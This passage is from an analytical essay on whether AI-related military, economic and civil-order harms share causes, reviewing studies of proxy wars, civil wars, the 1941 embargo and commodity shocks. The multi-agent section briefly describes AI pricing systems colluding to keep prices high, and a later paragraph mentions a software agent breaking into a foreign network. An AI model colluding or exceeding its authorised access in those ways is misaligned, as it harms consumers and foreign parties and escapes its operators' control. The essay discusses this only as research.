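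The paper's evidence that the risk was high is uneven. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. During one rushed alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, a single crew could physically launch nuclear missiles without authorisation. Both facts are alarming, but they concern nuclear accidents and don't show that a proxy war came close to spreading. The paper also cites a study of 58 cases in which a great power tried to protect an ally. The opponent escalated anyway in 41.4% of them, but many of the cases predate the Cold War. The Arab–Israeli war of 1973 is better evidence, because the United States raised its nuclear alert level while it and the Soviet Union were supporting opposite sides.

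A deeper difficulty is that the absence of a war cannot reveal which step of the model prevented it. The first set of invented numbers combined frequent escalation (5%) with very successful management (95%). If escalation were rare (1%) and management mediocre (75%), the result would be the same:

60 × 0.1 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.015

If AI made de-escalation five percentage points less successful, the risk would double under the first history but rise only from 0.015 to 0.018 under the second. So the paper's warning depends on its account of the Cold War being right, and that account needs evidence about how often proxy wars produced dangerous confrontations.

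The record is also too short to rule out much. The chance of 44 years without a great-power war is about 52% at a rate of 0.015 wars a year, and still 27% at twice that rate.

Kempkey and colleagues treat the Korean War as the closest call, since it ended in an armistice without a superpower war. But Chinese and American troops fought each other there for more than two years, in a war that had begun between two Korean governments. If China counts as a great power in 1950, Korea was a great-power war. Soviet pilots also fought American aircraft, and both superpowers kept quiet about it. The Cold War is therefore more reassuring about the United States and the Soviet Union than about the United States and China, the countries most likely to face each other in a crisis involving AI.

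### Shared causes among AI systems

AI systems can also fail by interacting with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides these failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal get in each other's way, as when two self-driving cars swerve into the same lane to avoid a crash. In conflict, systems with different goals fail to cooperate, for example because they serve rival armies. In collusion, systems cooperate when they should compete, as when two sellers' pricing programs keep prices high.

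The report lists seven risk factors, most of which can contribute to any of these failures whatever the systems' goals. They include private information, trouble making believable commitments, systems that destabilise each other by adapting, and small faults that spread through a network. Private information and commitment problems come from bargaining theory, and mutual adaptation is a form of feedback. In the linked position, too, bargaining problems and feedback are causes that appear in several models, and neither has to explain everything.

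A shared factor can reduce harm in one setting and increase it in another. A private communication channel would help two cars avoid each other, but it would also help two sellers fix prices. An official who noticed only that communication mattered in both cases might improve it everywhere and make collusion easier.

Hammond and colleagues also point out that developers can copy software cheaply, so one expensive AI system may run as millions of instances. Groups of AI agents already trade financial assets and recommend actions to military commanders. If a bank, an army and a news site all relied on the same model, one flaw could cause a bad trade, a false warning and a misleading story in the same week. The flaw would be a much more concrete shared cause than the erosion of norms, and the developer could fix it once for everyone. This scenario is an inference, though, because the taxonomy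 describes what could go wrong but not how often it does.

### A cause, or something that changes other causes

The models above treat AI as something that raises or lowers other rates, and research on earlier technology gives some support for this. Talmadge (2019), in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, examined three Cold War cases, which largely cast doubt on the idea that new technology is a main cause of escalation that leaders would otherwise have avoided. Technology was more likely to be an intervening variable, through which some other cause has its effect. *The People Behind the Guns*, published by South Asian Voices, summarizes Talmadge's view as being that a technology may be necessary for some kinds of escalation but is not enough without a political reason to escalate.

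On this view, the same software can have very different effects in different places. Suppose a targeting system triples the chance that a naval incident leads to shooting. The chance might rise from 0.1% to 0.3% between two friendly countries, but from 10% to 30% between two rivals who already dispute the waters. The system would then cause about a hundred times as many extra clashes per incident between the rivals. Settling the dispute could therefore do more good than improving the software.

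In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, Kroenig (2021) also argues that the effect of new technology depends on international politics. He expects it to reinforce stability when the United States and its partners adopt it. Chinese and Russian planners would probably disagree. If they put their own forces on higher alert in response, technology that American planners considered stabilising could make a crisis worse.

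AI may fit this pattern less well than Cold War technology did. Somebody has to launch a missile, but a software agent can break into a foreign network without anyone having decided to provoke that country. AI would be a direct cause of such an incident and could start a crisis, while only modifying how the crisis grew. Politics would still strongly influence what happened next, as Australia's mild response to an American company's agent suggests.

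### Civil wars that become international disputes

The claim that harms spread needs different evidence from the claim that they share causes. The best statistical evidence that harms spread concerns civil wars. In *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad*, Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz (2008) found that countries in civil war are substantially more likely to enter militarised disputes, in which one government threatens, displays or uses force against another. The increase was about as large as the decrease associated with both countries being democracies, which is one of the best-known findings in the study of war.

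A civil war could lead to a dispute with another state in several ways. Some disputes are about something other than the civil war. A neighbour might exploit the disorder to seize land it already wanted, as Iraq did when it attacked Iran after the 1979 revolution, or a government might start a quarrel abroad to distract its own people. A dispute could also grow out of the civil war itself. Foreign governments may back the rebels, as Libya did in Chad before sending its own troops. A government fighting rebels may chase them across a border or strike the country that shelters them.

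To distinguish these explanations, Gleditsch and his co-authors studied accounts of more than 400 disputes that coincided with civil wars. Most of the increase, and possibly all of it, came from disputes over the civil war itself. They found little evidence that opportunism or distraction explained the increase. Because the accounts show what the governments were fighting over, they are stronger evidence of a link than a correlation alone.

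Civil wars and international disputes can also cause each other. Liberia's support probably enabled rebels to start the civil war in Sierra Leone, and Sudan backed rebels in Uganda mainly because Uganda backed rebels in Sudan. A model with a single arrow from civil war to international dispute would miss these cases.

*International Conflict Involvement, Domestic Repression, and the Escalation of Civil Conflict* proposes another way that war abroad can lead to violence at home. A government that sends its army overseas has fewer soldiers to contain an insurgency, so rebels may take the chance to escalate. The article predicts that civil conflict is less likely to escalate if the government keeps up heavy repression during the foreign war. AI surveillance might let a government do this with fewer soldiers. That would weaken the link between foreign war and civil conflict, but the repression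 would itself be a civil-order harm.

The findings about civil war are limited evidence about AI. Most militarised disputes stay far short of war. A civil war is also much larger than a riot, and a foreign government has little reason to send troops because of a week of looting. If AI mostly caused brief unrest, this link would seldom matter. It would matter more if cheap drones and software let outsiders support rebels at lower cost, or helped rebels fight long enough for outsiders to take an interest.

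### The 1941 oil embargo

Economic coercion has also led to war. In July 1941 Japan, which had been fighting in China for four years, moved troops into southern Indochina. The United States froze Japanese assets, and within days the freeze became an oil embargo. Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined in. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had reserves for less than two years. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and invaded South-East Asia, where it later seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

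Under the embargo, Japan's navy had less fuel with every month of negotiation, so its leaders could expect to be weaker the longer they waited. Bargaining theory explains this well as a commitment problem, but it takes the balance of power as its starting point, and the embargo changed that balance. A purely military model could include Japan's shrinking fuel supply, but explaining why it was shrinking would require an economic model.

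But the embargo was itself a response to Japanese expansion. Washington wanted Japan to leave China, and Japanese leaders' refusal was another obstacle to peace. Even before the embargo, they had considered seizing South-East Asian oil. The embargo probably hastened the attack and made restraint harder to defend in Tokyo, but war might have come without it.

The case is also famous because it ended in war. The United States has embargoed Cuba since the early 1960s without a Cuban attack, and the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 ended without a war between its targets and the countries that imposed it. Cuba and the targets of the Arab embargo had more to lose from fighting or could find other supplies. Japan was already at war, had nearly run out of suppliers, and could seize another source of oil.

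The 1941 case only partly resembles modern chip controls. Losing access to advanced chips slows a country's AI industry over years, but it doesn't leave warships without fuel. An invader would also struggle to run captured chip factories without foreign machines, materials and engineers. Controls could still make a government feel that waiting would weaken its position, especially if it expected AI to decide the balance of power. The 1941 case makes a link between controls and escalation plausible, but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

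### The 2026 Iran war

Fighting in the Iran war of 2026 quickly affected the economy. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reconstructs the first days of the war to test how language models reason about an unfinished crisis. The United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February, and Iran struck back the same day. By 1 March, an oil refinery and a tanker had been attacked. On 2 March, Qatar, one of the largest exporters of liquefied natural gas, halted energy production. By 3 March, the war involved nine countries.

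This is direct evidence of spillover, because energy supplies stopped within days of the first strikes. It isn't necessarily evidence of economic harm in the sense of coercion between states or a self-reinforcing market collapse. If somebody attacked a refinery to make its owner's government change sides, that was economic coercion by military means, whereas a decision by Qatar to stop production to protect its workers would be damage from the war. The sequence of events alone doesn't show which of these happened.

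The language models in the study reasoned more reliably about economic and logistical questions than about ambiguous political ones. Perhaps it is easier to trace how a damaged refinery leads to a fuel shortage than to predict how a government will respond to a threat. If so, linked models may be more useful for forecasting a war's economic effects than for forecasting whether the war will spread. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on 42 questions about a single conflict.

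The near-boarding of the Chinese ship during the same war resembles the path in Model A, in which a smaller war puts two great powers at risk of a direct confrontation.

Governments can weaken some of these links without ending the original conflict. Energy reserves would reduce the economic effects of a war in the Gulf. A government imposing an embargo could publish realistic terms for lifting it, so that its opponent doesn't see war as the only way to end it. Agreements not to arm a neighbour's rebels would remove one reason for cross-border attacks. But the events of 1941 and the civil wars in Africa suggest that governments are least willing to accept such limits when they most need them.

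### When separate models are good enough

A link can be real and still too weak to matter much. If each civil war led on average to 0.2 international disputes, and each dispute led to 0.1 new civil wars, then 100 civil wars would lead to 20 disputes, which would lead to 2 more civil wars, and so on, for a total of about 102 civil wars. Someone studying civil wars alone would miss almost nothing. If the two numbers were 0.8 and 0.5, the total would be about 167, and a model of civil wars alone would be badly wrong.

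Even the weak version matters to someone trying to prevent international disputes, because about 20 of the disputes in it would not have happened without the civil wars. A link can therefore be important for one harm but not for another. The research on civil wars supports a fairly strong link in one direction. The cases of 1941 and 2026 don't provide a rate for any link, and none of this research measures how AI changes a link.

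A supporter of separate models could reasonably accept all of this and add a foreign-war variable to the civil-war model, or an oil variable to the military one. Separate models would then differ from linked ones mainly in degree. A shared cause need not indicate a shared mechanism, though a supporter of one theory might object that it must. The same false report can make a captain fire because he fears for his ship and an investor sell because he expects others to sell.

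### What the linked position has to rule out

Several of the shared variables are hard to measure. The quality of information, for example, could improve for intelligence analysts with better satellites while getting worse for people who see fabricated videos, and a single score would hide that difference. The gap between what AI can do and what people can control is also hard to measure. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write this gap as a subtraction, but concede that it is only shorthand because neither quantity has an agreed measure. They also warn that different pathways to disaster may interact without fitting a universal risk equation.

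Variables narrower than "information environment quality" would help. Researchers could record how many minutes pass between a warning and a decision, or what share of urgent intelligence reports an analyst compares with the original source. An organisation could change either of these and find out whether false alarms became less dangerous. The drawback is that a narrower variable is less likely to apply to every kind of harm. The time between warning and decision is a useful measure aboard a ship or on an exchange, but almost meaningless in an export-control office.

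A second problem is that a model can include too many links. Three harms can affect one another in six ways, and five shared variables can each affect all three harms, which makes 21 possible links. If each link can raise a risk, lower it or have no effect, there are about 10 billion possible models, and several will fit any past event. For example, a link between trade wars and military crises can explain why a crisis followed a trade war, and a variable that lowers the risk can explain why one didn't.

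The linked position can be tested only if its supporters say in advance which links do not exist. They could predict, for example, that checking reports more carefully will reduce mistaken attacks but leave export bans unchanged, or that riots will rarely cause international disputes unless they grow into rebellion. Gleditsch and colleagues came close to doing this, because many disputes over old quarrels would have counted against their explanation.

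## Do the same conditions predict different kinds of conflict?

If one process drives every kind of conflict, a condition that makes civil war more likely should also make wars between countries, coups and riots more likely. Researchers can check this by comparing many countries over many years. Their data don't cover trade wars or market crashes, so they can test a general theory only on military and civil-order harm.

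### Civil and interstate wars in one dataset

Political scientists have mostly studied civil wars and interstate wars separately. *Combining Civil and Interstate Wars* (Cunningham and Lemke, 2013) questions this separation, arguing that the main theories of conflict, including Fearon's account of private information and commitment problems, ought to apply to both.

Their data on onset covered country-years (one country in one year) from 1946 to 2006. They examined 14 correlates of war onset, in three sets, and found that nine had consistent effects on civil and interstate war. They also found that most variables had similar effects on how long both kinds of war last and how they end, and therefore doubted that studying the two separately was justified.

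Studies of this kind often report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and

odds ratio = odds with a condition ÷ odds without it

An odds ratio of 1 means the condition makes no difference. Suppose civil wars start in 2% of country-years in poor countries and 1% in rich ones. The odds are 0.0204 and 0.0101, so the odds ratio is about 2, close to the ratio of the two percentages. The two ratios can differ widely when events are common. If the percentages were 80% and 40%, the odds would be 4 and 0.67, and the odds ratio would be 6 even though the chance only doubled.

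Whether nine out of 14 is impressive depends on what counts as consistent. If two effects only had to point in the same direction, coin tosses would produce at least nine matches about one time in five. Counting two effects as consistent whenever the data can't tell them apart would also be lenient, because interstate wars are rare and estimates of their causes are imprecise. A single theory would still have to explain the five that weren't consistent.

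Using country-years may also make wars between countries look more like civil wars, because it leaves out what is distinctive about wars between countries. A country-year can easily record that a country is poor or autocratic, but it is poorly suited to recording the balance of power between two particular rivals, or a border that both claim. The bargaining model treats changes in that balance as a main cause of war.

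### When splitting the wars erases a finding

Cunningham and Lemke also split interstate wars into subsets and repeated the analysis. Well-known findings disappeared, including the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely if ever fight each other. If every such difference called for a separate theory, we would need several for interstate war alone.

Sample size could account for much of this loss. Suppose a condition halves the odds of war, and a dataset with 40 wars gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.90 for the odds ratio. Because the interval excludes 1, researchers would report a finding. Now suppose they split the wars into two groups of 20, and the condition has the same effect in each. The interval for each group widens to about 0.22 to 1.15, which includes 1, so they would no longer report a finding for either group, even though the wars in both have the same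 cause.

Comparing the two groups directly would be fairer. But with 20 wars in each, researchers could confidently tell the two odds ratios apart only if one were more than three times the other. The same problem affects the comparison of civil and interstate wars. Small samples make it equally hard to show that two kinds of war have different causes or the same ones.

John Vasquez's *The War Puzzle* (1993) suggests another reason a finding might vanish, which is that countries reach different types of war by different paths. Rivals of roughly equal strength tend to go to war over territory after forming alliances, building up arms and going through repeated crises, steps that strengthen the hard-liners on each side. A strong country that attacks a weak one has less need for allies or an arms race. On this account, a finding about alliances would disappear from a subset of unequal wars because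 it never applied to them. The finding should then be stronger among wars between equals, whereas a smaller sample alone would leave the average effect unchanged and only make it less certain.

Nicholas Sambanis made a similar objection to pooling civil wars. In *Do Ethnic and Nonethnic Civil Wars Have the Same Causes?* (2001), he found that ethnic wars had more to do with political grievances than with a lack of economic opportunity, and that having undemocratic neighbours or neighbours at war raised the risk. A later article, *Using Case Studies to Expand Economic Models of Civil War* (2004), used histories of individual countries to examine the mechanisms behind the statistics. A model can correctly predict a war that came about differently from how its designers expected.

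Pooling different kinds of civil war can hide the effects of oil. *Rethinking the Conflict "Resource Curse"* argues that oil wealth prevents centre-seeking civil wars, in which rebels try to take over the national government. An oil-rich government can afford a larger army, for example. But people in a region that produces oil may want to secede and keep the revenue. If oil halved the odds of centre-seeking wars and doubled the odds of separatist ones, pooling equal numbers of each would give an odds ratio of about 1.

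*Oil and Conflict* controls for fixed differences between countries, in effect comparing each country with itself over time, and finds no association between the value of oil reserves and the onset of civil war. Coup attempts were also uncorrelated with oil wealth. Oil may have no effect on political violence, or it may have opposite effects that cancel out. We can't tell which from a single estimate for all civil wars.

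Combining civil and interstate wars carries the same risk, because the combined estimate mostly reflects civil wars, which are more common. Suppose a condition tripled the odds of civil war but halved the odds of interstate war. With 180 civil wars and 40 interstate ones, the combined estimate would be that the condition multiplies the odds of war by roughly 2.2. Someone who saw only that figure would wrongly expect the condition to make interstate war more likely. Checking whether each variable has a consistent effect across the two kinds of war, as Cunningham and Lemke did, guards against this mistake.

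### Peacekeeping after both kinds of war

Conditions such as poverty are hard to change quickly, so it would be more useful to know whether the same remedy works for different kinds of conflict. Peacekeeping is the best-studied candidate. Virginia Page Fortna's *Inside and Out* (2003), which Cunningham and Lemke cite, found that peacekeeping prolongs peace after both civil and interstate wars.

A simple comparison of places with and without peacekeepers would be misleading, because governments and the United Nations don't send them at random. Suppose 100 wars have ended. Without peacekeepers, peace would fail in 60% of the 50 difficult cases and 20% of the 50 easy ones. Peacekeepers halve the risk wherever they go, but they go to 40 of the difficult cases and only 10 of the easy ones. Peace then fails in 26% of the places with peacekeepers and 28% of those without, so a policy that halves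 the risk appears to make almost no difference.

In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), Fortna addressed this problem for civil wars by examining where peacekeepers tend to go, then controlling for factors that might affect both their deployment and the difficulty of keeping the peace. With these controls, she found that peacekeeping made an important contribution to stability. Controls can only account for what researchers have measured, but her result is much better evidence than the raw comparison.

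Both general theories can explain why peacekeeping would help in civil and interstate wars. Peacekeepers can check whether each side is keeping its promises, and they can stop a stray shot from setting off retaliation. But their work usually depends on organised opponents who have agreed to stop fighting. A crowd outside a police station has made no such agreement, and a buffer zone would not help settle a dispute over chip exports. The finding shows that one remedy can work for both kinds of war, but not that it can work for military, economic and civil-order harm.

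### Riots, coups and purges

The unrest that AI might cause is closer to rioting than to civil war. *Beyond Civil War* (Cunningham and Lemke, 2014) examined whether variables that earlier research had identified as causes of civil war also affect riots, coups, purges, communal conflict (fighting between groups of civilians, such as religious communities) and one-sided violence against people who aren't fighting back. Several factors had similar effects on different kinds of violence, including ethnic diversity, population, terrain, economic development and the type of government.

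Cunningham and Lemke argue, plausibly, that many theories of civil war explain when people will become violent, but not why the violence is organised or why it targets the state. They recommend more research both on internal violence as a whole and on what is specific to civil war. This leaves room for separate models, because shared conditions might predict where violence is likely while other causes determine whether it becomes a riot, a coup or a rebellion.

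Together, the two studies compare civil wars with interstate wars and with riots, but they don't compare riots with interstate wars. Riots and interstate wars could have less in common with each other than either has with civil wars. If nine of 14 conditions had the same effect on interstate and civil wars, and nine of the 14 had the same effect on civil wars and riots, as few as four might have the same effect on all three.

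Even a condition that predicts every kind of violence may do so for different reasons. Fearon and Laitin (2003) interpreted low income as a sign of weak police and counterinsurgency forces, which make it easier for rebels to survive. Other researchers think that poor young men join rebellions because they have less to lose. Both explanations fit the same odds ratio, but training the police would address the first and creating jobs the second. Low income could predict riots for another reason, such as anger about the price of food.

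*The Logic of Political Violence*, an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, shows that until the early 1990s the worldwide trend in purges moved in almost the opposite direction to the trend in civil wars. Repression was also most common in richer countries than those where civil war was prevalent. These patterns seem to conflict with *Beyond Civil War*, but they come from simple plots, which don't hold other conditions constant as a statistical model can.

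Two harms can have different predictors even if one theory explains both. The same article explains repression and civil war with a single model, in which a government and its opponents each decide whether to use violence. The result is repression if only the government uses violence and civil war if both sides do. A stronger government could therefore cause more repression and fewer civil wars through one mechanism.

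### Four variables that predicted two kinds of collapse

Forecasting is a harder test, because a model that fits past conflicts may fail on new ones. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to predict instability two years ahead. They worked for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the Central Intelligence Agency.

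Goldstone and colleagues identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. These included civil wars and what they called adverse regime changes, which were mostly shifts from democracy towards authoritarian rule, but also collapses of central government and takeovers by radical revolutionaries. Episodes began in only about 1.9% of country-years, so they borrowed a method that medical researchers use for rare diseases. They matched each onset with three stable countries from the same region and year. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, they compared its condition in 1967 with that of three African countries that remained stable from 1965 to 1971. They excluded cases without suitable earlier data, which left 117 onsets.

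Goldstone and colleagues correctly classified about 80% of the onsets and 80% of the stable cases using only four variables: the type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and severe state-led discrimination against a minority. They then estimated the effects separately for episodes that began with civil war and those that began with regime change.

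| Condition | Odds ratio for civil war | Odds ratio for adverse regime change |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 28.5 | 157 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 2.7 (uncertain) | 13.2 |
| Partial autocracy | 7.0 | 17.3 |
| High infant mortality | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Conflict in four or more neighbours | 16.7 | 1.1 (uncertain) |
| State-led discrimination | 3.2 | 0.6 (uncertain) |

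The ratios for types of government use full autocracy as the baseline, and the ratio for infant mortality compares a country at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th. A ratio is uncertain if its 95% range includes 1. Some of the other ratios are also imprecise, such as the ratio of 157, whose range runs from about 21 to 1,164.

Factionalism was the most striking risk. In a partial democracy with factionalism, voters choose the leader in competitive elections, but polarised blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Goldstone and colleagues give the example of Thailand before the 2006 military coup. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the coding of factionalism counts some low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues tested this by adding direct measures of protest and violence, and the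 effects of government type did not change significantly.

They had expected different kinds of instability to need different and more complicated models, and were surprised that one short list of variables worked. They also tested variables that Fearon and Laitin had chosen to explain civil war. These correctly classified 69% of civil war onsets and 79% of adverse regime changes, so they worked better on events they were not chosen to explain.

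Goldstone and colleagues used the same list of conditions to predict civil war and regime change, but most of the conditions affected the two differently. Discrimination roughly tripled the odds of civil war but had no clear association with regime change. In the results shown in the table, conflict in neighbouring countries was clearly associated with civil war but not with regime change, although it was linked to regime change when they used two other sets of stable countries. Only infant mortality had nearly the same effect on both. This pattern resembles the linked-models position.

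The two kinds of event also overlap. About half of the 141 episodes combined several types of instability, as when the fall of a government led to a civil war. Goldstone and colleagues classified each of these episodes by the type that came first. The predictors may therefore be similar partly because one kind of instability caused the other.

As a further test, they forecast each year from 1995 to 2004 using only data from earlier years. Of the 21 countries that became unstable, 18 were in the fifth of countries that the model ranked most at risk. That fifth also included 233 country-years in which no instability followed, so a warning was correct only about 7% of the time. Without a warning, instability followed in about 0.3% of cases. The model was therefore much more useful for choosing which countries to watch than for predicting what would happen in any one of them.

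Goldstone and colleagues thought the model might describe resilience. A country with a united government, little discrimination and peaceful neighbours may be able to survive many different shocks. If so, each kind of conflict might need a separate model to explain what starts it, even though the same institutions help to contain several kinds. Officials would then have a reason to strengthen those institutions without knowing which harm AI will cause. But the model can't show that reforming a government would make a country safer. Goldstone and colleagues warn that countries often pass through the most unstable types of government on the way to democracy.

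### Forecasts that lost their accuracy

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the predictive power of the four-variable model varied substantially over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the same years that Goldstone and colleagues had used to test the model, and was relatively poor in more recent years.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 did not fully account for the decline. The uprisings were an obvious explanation because they occurred in autocracies, which the model generally treated as safer than partial democracies. Bowlsby and colleagues also found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time, and that researchers should be careful about treating successful predictions as evidence for a mechanism.

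Newer forecasting systems tend to predict different kinds of violence separately. *ViEWS* (2019), by Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, describes an early-warning system of the same name from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The system made separate monthly forecasts for conflicts involving a government, fighting between other armed groups, and attacks on civilians. The forecasts used much of the same information, including past violence, political institutions and economic conditions, but could weight it differently for each outcome.

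The designers wanted accurate forecasts and were not trying to settle a debate about theories. Their approach is still close to the linked position, especially because past violence of one kind can help predict another. But it covers only part of the comparison with AI, because the three outcomes do not include trade wars or market crashes and would exclude most riots.

*Lessons from an Escalation Prediction Competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes a contest in which 15 teams predicted changes in the number of deaths from conflicts involving governments. Most earlier forecasts had predicted only whether there would be violence in a given place. That is often easy, because a country at war this month will probably be at war next month. A forecaster who always predicts no change may therefore look accurate while missing every escalation.

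### What a shared predictor leaves open

Age predicts both heart attacks and broken hips, but a drug that prevents blood clots won't strengthen bones. Infant mortality also predicts political instability, though few people think that infant deaths directly cause civil wars or coups. It probably reflects poverty, poor public services and weak government, each of which could lead to violence in a different way. A shared predictor is a reason to look for a shared mechanism, but researchers still have to trace the steps in individual cases or find a change that affects only one of the possible causes.

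Most of these comparisons are also about onset, the start of a conflict. Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues (2019), in *Civilian Victimization and Ethnic Civil War*, note that research on onset has relied largely on structural variables, which are features of a country that change slowly. They instead examined how state violence against particular ethnic groups affects both onset and what happens afterwards. The level of such violence can change within weeks. A country's infant mortality rate, by contrast, barely changes between the day before a massacre and the day after, so it can't explain why a conflict escalated in that time.

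Country-level data also don't measure what people expect AI to change, such as how many minutes a captain has to check a warning or how quickly a fabricated video reaches a crowd. Two countries with the same income and type of government could differ greatly in both. The studies can therefore identify countries where an AI-related crisis might be harder to contain, but they can't test whether faster decisions or false information make different conflicts escalate for the same reason.

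The data in these cross-national studies predate advanced AI, ending in 2006 in *Combining Civil and Interstate Wars* and in 2004 in the study by Goldstone and colleagues. If the predictors of instability changed within a few years without AI, we have little reason to assume that the old odds ratios will hold when governments and rebels use it widely. Newer data will help only slowly, because wars are rare and AI is spreading to many countries at once. The countries that adopt AI first are also mostly rich and well governed, so in a simple comparison AI could appear to cause peace that those countries would have had anyway.

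## Does the same shock affect every kind of conflict alike?

Countries that adopt AI early already differ from other countries, so researchers can learn more from a sudden shock that nobody in the conflict controls. They can check whether violence changes most where the shock hits hardest. The best evidence of this kind comes from commodity prices and the weather. Like AI, they affect many conflicts at once, and researchers have studied their effects for decades.

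### Coffee and oil in Colombia

By the 1990s, Colombia's civil war had three sides: left-wing guerrillas, the government, and right-wing paramilitary groups that often worked with the army. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) examined how world commodity prices affected the violence in 978 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. Their records of more than 21,000 violent events came from newspapers and a network of Catholic priests who reported on remote areas.

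Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in places that a shock affects to different degrees. Suppose the price of coffee falls, and attacks rise from 5 to 9 a year in a district that grows coffee and from 4 to 6 in one that doesn't. Attacks rose by 2 more in the coffee district, and the method attributes those 2 to the fall in price. A national offensive that added two attacks everywhere would not change the result, nor would any permanent difference between the districts, such as their terrain. The method assumes that attacks would have changed by the same amount in both districts if the price had not fallen.

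Colombia exports so much coffee that violence there could reduce the harvest and raise the world price. Dube and Vargas therefore used only the price movements they could predict from exports by Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia. They also used rainfall and temperature to predict where farmers would grow coffee, in case violence had influenced planting. Oil prices posed less of a problem because Colombia had less than 1% of the world export market.

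Between 1997 and 2003, the price of coffee in Colombia fell by about half (Dube and Vargas report 68% because they measure the fall in logarithms). They estimate that, relative to places without coffee, the average coffee municipality had 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes and 14% more deaths as a result. Between 1998 and 2005, the price of oil almost quadrupled, and the average oil-producing municipality had 14% more paramilitary attacks. So violence rose when one price fell and when another rose. The oil boom had no clear effect on guerrilla attacks, so even within one war, the same shock affected one armed group's attacks much more clearly than another's.

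Coffee and oil prices had opposite effects, but the sizes of these effects are less certain than their directions. The published percentages appear to divide each effect by the number of years over which the price changed. For example, the regression implies about 0.63 more guerrilla attacks a year in the average coffee municipality at the 2003 price than at the 1997 price, but the published 18% corresponds to 0.09 attacks, a seventh of that.

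### Cheap recruits and rich spoils

Dube and Vargas explain the contrast with two mechanisms. The first is opportunity cost, what people give up to fight. Growing coffee takes many workers, so when its price falls, rural wages fall too, and armed groups can recruit more cheaply. The second is rapacity. Producing oil takes few workers, so a higher oil price raises wages little but gives armed groups more to steal.

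Data on wages and government revenue fit this account. In the average coffee municipality, a 1% fall in the coffee price reduced rural wages by 0.56% and working hours by 0.43%, compared with places that grew no coffee. A rise in the oil price had no clear effect on wages or hours, but it increased the revenue of municipal governments in oil areas, and paramilitaries there kidnapped more politicians and community leaders. Armed groups also stole the oil itself, and one journalist reported that Colombia's main pipeline was full of holes.

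A simple model combines the two mechanisms. Suppose that n fighters can capture a share of 0.01 × √n of the income they are able to steal, V, and divide it equally. People join until a fighter earns no more than a worker's wage, w:

0.01 × √n × V ÷ n = w, which gives n = (0.01 × V ÷ w)²

If V is 100,000 and the wage, w, is 100, there are 100 fighters. If a coffee slump halves the wage to 50 and reduces V to 80,000, the number of fighters rises to 256, even though there is less to steal. If an oil boom instead raises V to 150,000 and leaves the wage at 100, there are 225 fighters. These numbers are invented, but in an earlier draft Dube and Vargas used a more general model with the same logic, which they adapted from work by Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó.

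The Colombian result is weaker evidence against a single theory than it first appears, because one mechanism can produce opposite effects. People compare fighting with working, so what matters is the ratio of spoils to wages, not the price of exports. A supporter of one theory could reasonably say that "a price rise" was the wrong variable. But an official who knew only that a price was about to rise still couldn't tell whether to expect more violence or less.

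The evidence for the mechanisms is also indirect, since nobody counted recruits. Dube and Vargas tested several other explanations. Farmers might have replaced coffee with coca, the raw material of cocaine, and armed groups might have fought over it, but satellite images showed no sign of that switch. Local governments in oil areas might have hired paramilitaries for protection, but paramilitary massacres increased as well, and the oil price had no clearly larger effect where parties with paramilitary links had controlled the council.

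### Forty-six natural experiments

Colombia could be unusual. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) combined 46 natural experiments on prices and armed conflict within countries. Blair and colleagues screened more than 3,300 search results and kept only studies in which the price changes plausibly came from outside the conflict. Of the 46 studies, 37 provided enough information to put their results on a common scale. The table gives the results from a 2020 draft by Blair and colleagues. An estimate of 0.01 means that when a price is one standard deviation higher (a typical fluctuation for that place), conflict is 0.01 standard deviations higher.

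| Commodity | Number of estimates | Average among these studies | Average allowing for real differences between places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 (uncertain) |
| Oil and gas | 13 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Minerals dug by hand, such as river diamonds | 16 | 0.004 | 0.004 (borderline) |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 (uncertain) | 0.003 (uncertain) |
| Several commodities together | 10 | 0.004 (uncertain) | 0.006 (uncertain) |
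| All, with equal weight for each type | 88 | −0.001 (uncertain) | 0.004 (uncertain) |

On average, price changes had no detectable effect on conflict, but crop and oil prices had opposite effects, as in Colombia. This might partly explain why earlier studies of different goods disagreed.

The estimates look tiny partly because violence varies for many reasons besides prices, but they can still imply large changes in violence when prices move a lot. Blair and colleagues calculate that the 190% rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 reduced attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55%.

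The result for crops is less secure than the result for oil. The first average describes the studies in the sample. The second, which is a better guide to places nobody has studied, could be zero for crops. One reason may be that crops are a poor stand-in for work that needs many people. Blair and colleagues mention research in which higher banana prices worsened conflict around large plantations but not where small farms grew the fruit. Afghan wheat, which uses relatively little labour, may be another exception.

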